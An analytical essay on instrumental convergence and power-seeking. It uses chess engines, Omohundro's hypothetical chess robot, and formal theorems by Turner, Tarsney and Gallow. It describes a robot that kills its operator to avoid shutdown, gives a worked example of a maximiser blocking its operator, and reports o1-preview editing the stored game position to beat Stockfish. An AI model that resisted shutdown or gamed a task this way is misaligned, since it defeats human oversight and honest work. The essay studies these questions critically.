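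In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the signal at that distance was faint. In puzzles with two good lines of play, interfering with the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the calculation through both main types of component in Leela's network and found that the network processes tactical considerations in parallel.

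The network can also find the right move and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers found the winning move but the final output was wrong. Of these, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead was working normally, and in 97% of cases its estimate of the result was higher after the winning move than after the move it played. The late layers favoured safe play, and when the researchers pushed the network's activity away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Safe play is usually a good way to win, so training strengthened the preference for it, and in these positions that preference kept the network from playing the winning move.

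### What MIRI takes from Stockfish

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless governments intervene, uses Stockfish to explain what it means by a goal. *The Problem*, MIRI's essay for general readers, points out that nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish play less strongly. But Stockfish is very flexible about how it wins. If an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another, and it often anticipates the block several moves ahead. MIRI calls a system's behaviour goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has desires or emotions.

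The essay argues that any system able to complete long tasks in a surprising world will need the same combination of persistence and flexibility. Such a system would treat people in its way as obstacles, just as it would a wall.

Stockfish supports the first part by showing that a machine can combine a rigid aim with flexible tactics and foresight. It is weaker support for the second part, because the only obstacles it deals with are chess moves. Premise 3 has to justify the step from countering an opponent's bishop to stopping an opponent from pulling the power cable. Stockfish's rigidity also comes from code that people wrote, which makes the program choose the highest number every time. A trained system may be less single-minded, as Leela's failed sacrifices suggest. MIRI itself says that goal-orientedness isn't sufficient for superintelligence, since Stockfish would otherwise already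 be superintelligent.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives a fuller version of the chess robot from his 2008 talk. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Like the coffee robot, it acquires the sub-goal of staying switched on. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and its utility function includes no penalty for murder.

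The robot might also break into computers to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and rob banks to pay for chess books and lessons. It would keep copies of itself in different places in case one was destroyed. It would resist an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because that would leave less time for chess.

Omohundro's robot has a utility function that counts games over its whole future, while AlphaZero's training rewarded the result of each game separately. Money for chess lessons is useless to a system that maximises only the result of the game in progress. The robot also acts in the physical world and can predict the effects of its actions. In the talk, Omohundro limited his reasoning about self-modification to systems with this kind of foresight. He did not present the robot as a description of any chess program then in use.

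Engines have become far stronger since 2008 but have shown no sign of guarding their power supply, so skill at chess isn't what separates them from the robot.

### Why real engines do not behave like this

According to the Utrecht essay from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a chess program never acts beyond the board because its search space contains only chess moves. The essay concedes that an algorithm with a wider range of actions could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. If we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, it says, we should not be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. But the essay argues that the danger then comes from what we let the drone do, and that assuming a harmless chess program can take such actions presupposes the danger that needs to be shown.

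The experiments with altered rules are a small test of the Utrecht explanation, and the results fit it very well. Whenever Tomašev and colleagues made a new kind of move legal, AlphaZero used it. In the versions that allowed them, sideways pawn moves appeared in 99.6% of games and self-captures in 52.5%. A good optimiser will use the actions available to it. But people had to change the rules and train a new network each time, and AlphaZero never played an illegal move.

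*Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to MIRI's essay describing Stockfish as having a clear goal, because a chess bot receives no reward for winning once its training is over. The bot doesn't insist that it has won if the opponent makes an illegal move, look for extra games to win, or set traps designed for weak players.

The point about reward is not very convincing. A coffee robot that has finished training can go on charging its battery before each delivery without further reward, because training has already shaped its policy. The other argument is better. Many different utility functions would produce the same chess moves, so training on chess can't favour one of them over another. Only a few would lead to behaviour that looks like "trying to win" in the wider world, and any part of the network devoted to the outside world would waste computing power.

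Some evidence suggests that skill stays close to the training domain even within chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network that plays without search and has a grandmaster-level rating of 2750. In Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, its rating drops close to amateur level. If shuffling the back row weakens the network this much, we should not expect it to have learned how to win by acting beyond the board, such as by stealing a computer.

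In the discussion under the post, a MIRI staff member who worked on *The Problem* agreed that chess engines are safe but gave a different reason, arguing that they do pursue goals but have a very small action space, the set of actions open to them. A chess move is little more than a pair of squares, and there are only 64 × 64 = 4,096 such pairs. Someone could list every possible output and check that none is dangerous, which is impossible for a system that writes text or controls a computer. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI claim that a chess bot would become dangerous with enough optimisation. *The Problem* used Stockfish only to show that machines can surpass people at a cognitive task and pursue one goal through a long game.

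Part of this dispute is about the word "goal". The post's author uses it for systems whose behaviour has a simple description both inside and outside their training domain. The MIRI staff member also applies it to a system that reliably steers towards an outcome within its domain. Stockfish has a goal of winning only by the second definition, but both sides expect it to do the same things. They disagree about systems with wider abilities. The author replied that the narrowness of the training environment matters more than the number of outputs. The author thinks you could train a language model to play excellent chess without giving it any desire to win.

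### What has to be added

Giving Stockfish more actions would not be enough to turn it into Omohundro's robot. Suppose a programmer added "disable the off switch" to its list of moves and changed nothing else. The move would leave the pieces where they were and give the opponent the next turn. The search would therefore treat it as a pass, which is nearly always a bad idea in chess.

The machine also needs a model that includes itself, as something that chooses the moves and that someone can turn off. Suppose its expected score is 0.8 if the game runs to the end, and an abandoned game scores 0. Its model includes a 10% chance that the operator will close the program first, so the expected score from playing normally is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The machine can also use a turn to prevent the operator from closing the program. Losing that turn lowers its expected score for a completed game from 0.8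 to 0.76. Since 0.76 is still more than 0.72, a maximiser will block the operator.

If we remove the operator from the machine's model, it compares 0.8 with 0.76 and plays normally. If we keep the operator but remove the extra action, the machine correctly predicts the danger but can do nothing about it. Omohundro's reasoning applies only if a machine has both the operator in its model and the extra action available, and a chess engine has neither.

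Whether the machine has a reason to avoid being turned off also depends on how its objective scores an interruption. Suppose the same machine has a bad position, with an expected score of −0.5. An abandoned game still scores 0, so the machine would score higher if someone turned it off, and it might have a reason to arrange this. Self-preservation follows from most objectives that a machine can achieve only by continuing to run, but not from every way of scoring outcomes.

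### Do general systems need a world model?

Programmers give a chess engine its world model by writing down the rules. More general systems may have to learn one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that a system can't become good at a wide enough range of long tasks without learning a world model.

The theorem covers systems that are given a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal might be to reach the kitchen, then pick up a cup, then reach the desk. A goal can also include alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer who can. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in a goal, and let *δ* be the system's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed with probability 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1, the system must succeed with probability at least 0.72. The system must meet this standard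 for every goal of up to *n* steps, although the proof uses only a small selection of them.

Now let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can give the system goals and observe its choices can estimate *P* with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.24 when *n* is 11, 0.07 when *n* is 101, and 0.02 when *n* is 1,001. The longer the tasks the system can handle, the more accurate the model we can recover from its choices.

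The proof works by offering the system carefully chosen bets. Suppose a robot presses a lift button and we want to know how often the lift comes. We tell the robot that it can turn left, and succeed if the lift comes at most three times in ten attempts, or turn right, and succeed if it comes more than three times. A competent robot will choose the bet that is more likely to succeed. We repeat the bet with thresholds of four, five and six, and from the point where the robot changes direction we can infer roughly how often it would expect the lift to come. We don't have to look inside the robot, because its policy already contains the information.

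Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. But they also proved that a system that only has to get the right result immediately after its first action can be perfect without containing any information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the main result to systems that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough.

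The theorem supports part of premise 3. A system that can handle many long tasks in offices and computer networks must have learned a good deal about how they work. The theorem does not apply to a chess engine, which has a single goal. It also doesn't show that a general system would understand its own off switch. It assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a robot that has been switched off for good can't reach any other state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover permanent shutdown, the event that matters most to Omohundro's robot.

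The theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events. If the chance of a temporary shutdown is 1%, with *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the permitted error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the system could satisfy the theorem while treating a shutdown as impossible. Richens and colleagues add that their result proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses it to plan. Establishing premise 3 for a particular system still requires finding out what its model covers and which actions the system can take.

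### Language models against a chess engine

Language models are a useful comparison because they were trained on a great deal of text about both chess and computers. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, told several of them to win a game against Stockfish. The models played Black and, as Fortune (2025) reported, entered their moves through a command line, which also let them use the computer in other ways. They could reason in a text box before each move. Stockfish was much stronger than any of them, so they had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play.

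TIME published results for seven models, each of which had played hundreds of games. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after researchers gave them hints. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not try. A later summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) adds OpenAI's o3 to the models that interfered.

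In one game that it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful chess engine, not necessarily to win fairly. It then altered the computer's record of the position to give itself a winning advantage, and the engine, Stockfish, resigned. Omohundro described a similar possibility in 2008, saying that if a chess robot's utility function is based on the number in its register of wins, the robot can increase that number without playing chess.

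The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade and co-wrote the study, told TIME that companies often change their models without telling anyone. The researchers left out early tests of o1-preview, which had produced higher rates. Those rates later fell, perhaps because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. DeepSeek's service was unstable at the time, and R1 had less chance to think, so its figure may be too low. The wording of the task also had a large effect. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a report on Chess.com, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never interfering to doing so more than two-thirds of the time after researchers told them that Stockfish was exceptionally strong and could not be confused.

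López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that the biologist Carl Bergstrom thought it was wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating for using the moves available to it. López adds that nobody seems to have properly told the models to make only legal moves, and that it would be more worrying if they had been told to and ignored the instruction.

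This is a fair criticism of the headlines. The models had learned the rules of chess, and o1-preview's note distinguishes winning from winning fairly, but the instructions didn't make entirely clear which the researchers wanted. A model that played fairly also had almost no chance of winning, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would interfere when it had a reasonable chance of winning honestly.

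For premise 3, though, it doesn't matter whether we call the behaviour cheating. Stockfish and o1-preview both had the objective of winning the same game, but Stockfish could only move pieces. o1-preview, a much weaker player, had information that the game was stored on a computer and the means to change it, and sometimes won by doing so. This is good evidence that a broader model of the world and a wider range of actions can make new sub-goals available, even to a system with little skill at the original task. It isn't evidence for the rest of Omohundro's argument, because interfering with the board is a way to win one game and has nothing to do with staying switched on or collecting resources.

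Neither o1 nor o3-mini tampered with the game, although both had the same access as o1-preview. Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since o1 was more powerful than o1-preview. TIME's report suggests that OpenAI may have strengthened the models' safeguards, but it does not establish whether the company blocked this particular trick or made the models more honest in general. Either way, a system that can use an unintended strategy will not always do so, which is why the argument also needs premise 6.

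Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, regard the chess game as a single toy example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. They built eight other tests, including one in which a model has to record the day's sales and can reach its quota only by including invalid ones. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Telling models explicitly not to exploit particular features of their environment, the kind of instruction López found missing from the chess experiment, reduced the rate of gaming substantially, but not to zero.

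## Which sub-goals would serve almost any objective, and what has been proved about them?

Omohundro expected systems with almost any goal to behave much like his chess robot. He and Bostrom each listed convergent sub-goals. According to the philosopher Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*, both lists include survival, keeping the same final goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Bostrom's also includes better technology.

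Omohundro also expected systems to make their preferences consistent, but Bostrom is less sure that consistency is always useful. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never bets, it has little reason to work on correcting those beliefs.

### Five sub-goals and the reasons for them

Like the coffee robot, an agent can usually do more for its goal if it keeps running. Bostrom points out that this gives it a reason to keep running even if it places no value on survival itself.

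Keeping the same final goal is useful for a similar reason, so Omohundro's chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers. Bostrom thinks software has more reason to protect its goals than to protect itself. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as the other copies share its goal.

An agent may still have reason to change its own goals in some cases. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might already want to become more compassionate. Or it might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision.

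Greater intelligence generally leads to better decisions, but how much an agent needs depends on its situation. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to know much itself. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent that could become the first superintelligence and shape the whole future would place a very high value on improving its own mind.

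Better technology lets the agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. The agent has to weigh this benefit against the time and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it.

Resources are useful because almost any physical project needs matter and energy. Even an agent whose goals concerned only its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences, or computers for planning. Bostrom expects the cost of expanding into space to fall dramatically once an agent can build probes that copy themselves, since it would have to launch only one successfully. If the agent lacks this technology, or equally powerful rivals already hold the resources, expansion may not be worth the investment.

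### Useful is not the same as pursued

Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these sub-goals because they would help with a wide range of final goals. Thorstad challenges this inference with the example of robbing a bank, which he would not do even though it could help him achieve his goals. He regards the claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently as much stronger still.

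Thorstad leaves the bank alone for moral reasons, but an agent without morals can also pass up something useful. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail.

Some people reply that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. The objection holds for some drawbacks, such as a dislike of the work involved. But delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for most goals that an agent wants to reach soon and reliably, and greater ability should reduce both.

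In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Sharadin argues that we first need to settle what it means to promote a goal. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires something to compare the action with. Suppose we always compare it with doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by leaving the employer alone, doing nothing guarantees the job, yet it wouldn't count as promoting that goal because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative. One action *rather than* another promotes a goal if it gives the goal a better chance of success than the other would.

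On this account, acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves almost every goal better than acquiring none. Sharadin compares this to a man called Brett, who will do better by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, almost whatever he wants. We need to worry about Brett only if he has no other options. We could keep a superintelligence from having to choose between extreme resources and none by guaranteeing it a moderate income.

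It would be alarming if acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources promoted almost every goal, but Sharadin thinks it doesn't. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars is no better than one dollar. An agent could always use more resources for an open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, but nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Even when having a fortune would serve an open-ended goal better than having a modest sum, pursuing the fortune may serve it worse, because the pursuit is harder and can go more badly wrong.

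Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal's content. On this account, extra money doesn't promote his goal of buying gum, because it doesn't make the world more like one in which he has bought it. But the account has trouble explaining how ordinary means promote goals, since charging a battery doesn't make the world more like one in which coffee has been delivered either. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability.

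The gum example is good evidence against the claim that every goal calls for unlimited resources, but it is less convincing for a maximiser with time to spare. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly, for as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. A maximiser also compares an action with all its alternatives, not just one. To predict its behaviour, we need to know how often gaining resources or options would be the best choice, and several researchers have tried to prove results about this.

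### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The first lets it pick any one of four outcomes, and the second leads to a single outcome. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, independently and at random. Each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and four of them are behind the first door, so the agent chooses that door with probability 4/5.

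This result doesn't depend on what the outcomes are, which is why it can seem to predict so much from so little. But it does depend on several assumptions:

- **The agent chooses after going through.** If a machine picked one of the four outcomes at random, the agent would be equally likely to prefer either door.
- **The utilities are independent.** If the four outcomes were copies of one another, with the same utility, the probability would also fall to 1/2.
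- **The doors cost the same.** If going through the first door costs *c* units of utility, the agent chooses it with probability 0.8 − *c* + *c*⁵/5. At a cost of 0.3, that is almost exactly 1/2.
- **The goals are random.** If the designers trained the agent to want what is behind the second door, and the training worked, it will go through the second door.

The theorems that follow have more complicated settings, but much of the dispute about them concerns these same assumptions.

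### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

The earliest of these models, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), divides the universe into regions and doesn't use random goals. At each step, the agent acts in every region, and its actions can use up or produce resources. Each region's final state has a value, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest total. The agent is indifferent to a region if all of that region's possible states have the same value.

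Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan within such a region that may need resources to get started but eventually replaces them. Building solar panels uses energy, for example, but the panels later generate at least as much. Let *u* be the highest total score the agent can achieve elsewhere without any resources from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would supply what the agent needs for a plan that scores more than *u*, then every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region.

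They extend the result to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let *Δ* be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes resources if the plan scores more than *u* + *Δ* elsewhere. If *u* is 10 and the plan scores 13, an agent with a *Δ* of 2 will take them, but the theorem doesn't determine what an agent with a *Δ* of 4 will do. This makes premise 6 quantitative, because the agent might leave the resources alone only if it cares enough about the region to offset what it could gain elsewhere.

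In their "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in certain regions. Suppose it is indifferent to a region with four bits, and there are four 0s in a region it cares about. It will burn the four bits and use the energy to turn the 0s into 1s. If it also values 1s in the first region, it will still burn or change the 0s there until at most one is left. Either outcome would probably upset people who lived in the first region and had their own preferences about its bits.

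The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave us alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even if there is more energy elsewhere, such agents would leave Earth's resources alone only if they would lose more than they gained by taking them too, which they think is implausible. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre contain roughly another 100 million. Others have argued that trade would make AI systems cooperative. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with people, but only while trade gets it more than force would.

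The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and they depend mostly on the assumption that the agent can gain more resources than it uses up in acquiring them. The agent in the model is close to omniscient, so it knows which plans will yield a net gain. A real system might not find those plans, or might expect people to resist. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, and can represent its death only through a special rule that takes away its actions. The model therefore supports the claim about resources much better than the claim about survival.

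### Power in a world with two rooms

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered what an agent would do across a range of goals. They used Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state.

In their main example, as Thorstad presents it, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. It can't undo any of these choices. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay only in the lower one. If it visits the upper one, it has to go back down on the next step. Shutting down leads to a single state that lasts forever.

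Turner and colleagues compare these options using visit distributions, which record how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, staying in one state forever counts as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 visits in total. A policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. An agent that has shut down has only one possible visit distribution. An agent in the lower state on the left has two, and one in the corresponding state on the right has three.

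Power, on their definition, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If *g* is the discount factor, the power of a state *s* is:

power(s) = (1 − g)/g × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here *V(s)* is the value of the state to an agent that acts optimally, and *R(s)* is the reward for being there now. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor (1 − *g*)/*g* converts the total into something like an average reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as *g* approaches 1.

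If the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the results are:

| Position | Power | Power when *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower state of the left-hand room | (2/3 + *g*/2)/(1 + *g*) | 0.59 |
| Right-hand room | 2/3 | 0.67 |

An agent that has shut down keeps receiving one state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. In the right-hand room, it can stay in the better of two states, and the higher of two random rewards is 2/3 on average. On the left, it can be in a good upper state only every other step.

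These figures depend on how we draw the rewards, but Turner and colleagues also proved a more general result. For any reward function, we can list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. An option is better on "most" reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the alternative. A tie is enough, so the claim is weaker than "most" suggests. For example, when *g* is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and left and right are equally likely to be best.

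The theorems apply when one set of options contains a copy of another. If we can relabel the states so that every visit distribution available on the left becomes one available on the right, then the right has at least as much power for most reward functions. Moving right is also at least as likely to be optimal as moving left, provided no other action leads to either room. By the same reasoning, for most reward functions, both rooms are better than shutting down.

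Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise their average reward over time tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. In this example, shutting down takes no longer than entering a room, so the agent doesn't face the trade-off that made it worthwhile for the coffee robot to ignore its off switch at some discount factors. The theorems also assume that the agent always acts optimally, which no trained system does.

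### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead it to the first set, we can rearrange them so that they lead it to the second.

A simplified game of Pac-Man illustrates the theorem. It has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a maximiser avoids the ghost in the other four. The theorem also covers procedures that don't maximise anything, such as one that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, goes to the ghost if the number is 1, and otherwise avoids it. It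 doesn't cover a procedure that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are, because that procedure is not retargetable.

The effect is stronger when there are several ways to redirect the procedure. In Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli compare moving down with the four other first actions. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to choose one of the other four as lead it to move down. The reasoning is the same as in the two-door example, but applied to actions instead of outcomes.

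For trained systems, the settings are the inputs to training, such as the reward function, and the behaviour is that of the resulting policy. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because we want methods that can teach a system many different tasks. They do not assume that a system's final goal is the reward it was trained on. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár published another extension of the original model in 2023.

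This makes the theorems much more realistic in one respect, but they still count all the possible settings equally, and engineers don't choose reward functions at random. In May 2023, Turner himself added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the original result, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend. He objected that it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and thought the later paper with Tadepalli treated them more realistically.

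### Can we rank options by power?

Tarsney wanted a result that didn't depend on discounted rewards or on a universe divided into regions. His agent moves through a finite decision tree and maximises expected utility, using a utility function that can rank the final outcomes in any way. Each strategy for the rest of the tree gives every outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

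To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must not change how probable the utility function is. The draw must not rule out any range of utility functions. And the agent must, with probability 1, care about some outcomes more than others. Unlike the two-door example, these conditions do not require the utilities to be independent.

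A kind of power is then *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets the conditions. Tarsney examines four kinds:

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence |
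|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | All of those lotteries, plus every slight variation on them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | All of those relabelled lotteries, plus every slight variation on them | Strict |

Inclusion is not absolutely convergent because the agent's favourite lottery in the stronger position may already be available in the weaker one. In that case, the agent is indifferent between the two positions. Interiority rules out this indifference because, whatever the agent's favourite lottery in the weaker position, the stronger position lets it move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

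Relabelling outcomes weakens the result, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and another with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the names of the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available by going down, so going down offers more power in the permuted sense. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it has the opposite preference. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

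Several of Bostrom's sub-goals fit this framework. A dead agent has only one lottery, whatever happens without it, while a living agent can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing and has others as well. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources such as money, energy and computing power may improve the agent's chances whatever it wants, which would give it power in the sense of interiority. Tarsney admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

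Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, it is obviously worth having, but so is something as minor as birthday candles if they are free. Tarsney replies that his results also show that an agent may give things up or take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.8 from a strong position and 0.5 from a weak one. To move from the weak position to the strong one, it will accept up to a 37.5% risk of an outcome worth 0.

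The bigger difficulty is that most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others, so neither option offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have a choice between two positions. In one, it can eliminate an outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each.

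An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, will eliminate the bad outcome, because that gives an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good outcome gives 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, will boost the good outcome, because that gives 1/2, while eliminating a bad one gives 1/3. We can't say which position offers more useful power until we know which kind of agent is more common. This limits premise 4, because even a perfect maximiser may have no general reason to prefer the option that looks more powerful to us.

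### What Gallow's random agent does

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assumes that how much the agent values one possible world is independent of how much it values another, and that a world is as likely to be better than average by a given amount as to be worse by that amount. He then proves that in any single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

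This is consistent with the coffee robot's preference for charging first, because that robot wants the coffee to arrive. An agent with a random goal is as likely to want the coffee not to arrive, and charging then makes an unwanted delivery more likely. Charging is therefore not a good means to a goal drawn at random. It becomes useful for both goals only if the robot can decide later what to do with the battery.

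With more options or later decisions, Gallow does find three biases:

- **Less left to chance.** If there are three or more actions and the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, it is more likely to choose actions with predictable results. A gamble averages over many outcomes, so it is rarely the very best option.
- **More choices later.** If the agent can take a prize today or wait for a choice among others, it will probably wait, for the same reason that it would choose the door with four outcomes.
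- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose that changing its desires would make the agent choose *a* over *b*. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever it prefers now. Even if it also cares about whether its desires change, it is comparing one possible world with the better of two. If we draw all three utilities from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because the agent can't be sure what its smarter self will choose. A bias towards having more choices can also work against survival. If the safe option leads to no further choices, but surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another, the agent is more likely to play.

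The roulette example depends on the safe option offering no further choices. In most situations, an agent that stays alive will have more choices than one that may be dead, so the same bias would usually favour survival. Gallow could accept this, since he claims that we have to look at the particular decision.

Gallow's disagreement with Tarsney about survival comes mainly from how they describe outcomes. Tarsney supposes that a living agent can obtain the dead agent's lottery by doing nothing. Gallow counts being dead and being alive but idle as different worlds, because the agent might care about the difference. If every action leads to its own set of worlds, no option can include another, and Tarsney's strongest results no longer apply. Gallow is right that we shouldn't rule out such preferences in an agent we know nothing about, but many objectives people give machines ignore these differences.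 A robot that cares only about whether the coffee arrives does not care whether its battery was full, so it can treat a full battery purely as a means.

Gallow also notes that an action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Tarsney answers that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is a fair point about how much risk to accept, but the biases Gallow describes don't establish a probability anywhere near 50%.

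### Dreamland

Thorstad criticises the method of counting states. In his version of the two-room example, shutting down leads to Dreamland instead of a single state. Dreamland is a huge network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and the agent can move freely within it but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything in the two rooms, and by the theorem most reward functions then favour entering it.

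The two doors show the same effect. If we put 1,000 outcomes behind the second door and draw their utilities independently, the first door's four outcomes include the best outcome only 0.4% of the time. If the 1,000 outcomes all have the same utility, they count as one, and the agent again chooses the first door with probability 4/5.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much the same. But then we can't predict what the agent will do by counting states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on counting states too.

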